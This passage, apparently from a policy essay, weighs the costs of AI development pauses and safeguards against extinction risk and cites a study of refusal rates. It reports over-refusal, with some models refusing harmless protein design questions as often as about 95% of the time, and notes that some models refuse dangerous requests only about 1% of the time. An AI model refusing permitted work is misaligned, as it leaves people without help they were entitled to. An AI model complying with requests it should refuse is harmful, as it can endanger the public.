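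Long delays that bind every developer also favor the critic. In a worldwide ten-year pause, d is 10 and nobody else supplies the model. If s is also close to one, the first example's V and p give a loss of 10 million lives, 200 times the loss from one company's six-month delay. If p were 30%, which is reasonable because the benefit has ten more years to arrive, the loss would be 30 million. The pause would then have to cut the probability of extinction by nearly 0.4 percentage points, about what the critic claimed for the six-month delay. Surveys of AI researchers suggest the risk is large enough to allow such a cut, but supporters would have to explain how ten years of waiting would make AI safer. If the worst plausible catastrophe would kill a million people, the pause would do more harm than good even if it were certain to prevent it.

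A safeguard that does not reduce risk fails the test at any disproportion factor, because multiplying zero benefit by ten still gives zero. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused about 1% of the time. A filter on another company's model therefore adds protection only if that model is more capable than these three.

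More refusals don't necessarily mean more safety either. On 141 protein design questions, the models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risky questions from harmless ones, although six models refused more often. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors and refused no more of the risky questions. Weidener and colleagues work for a company that had run into such refusals, but they published their main questions and code, so others can check the results.

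Sometimes a safeguard has no measured effect only because nobody has tested it. A developer could test a filter by giving volunteers a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, turning the filter on for only some of them, and comparing how far each group gets. Until someone does this, a filter may be a reasonable precaution if it leads to 22 additional deaths a year, but 3,300 would require better evidence that it works.
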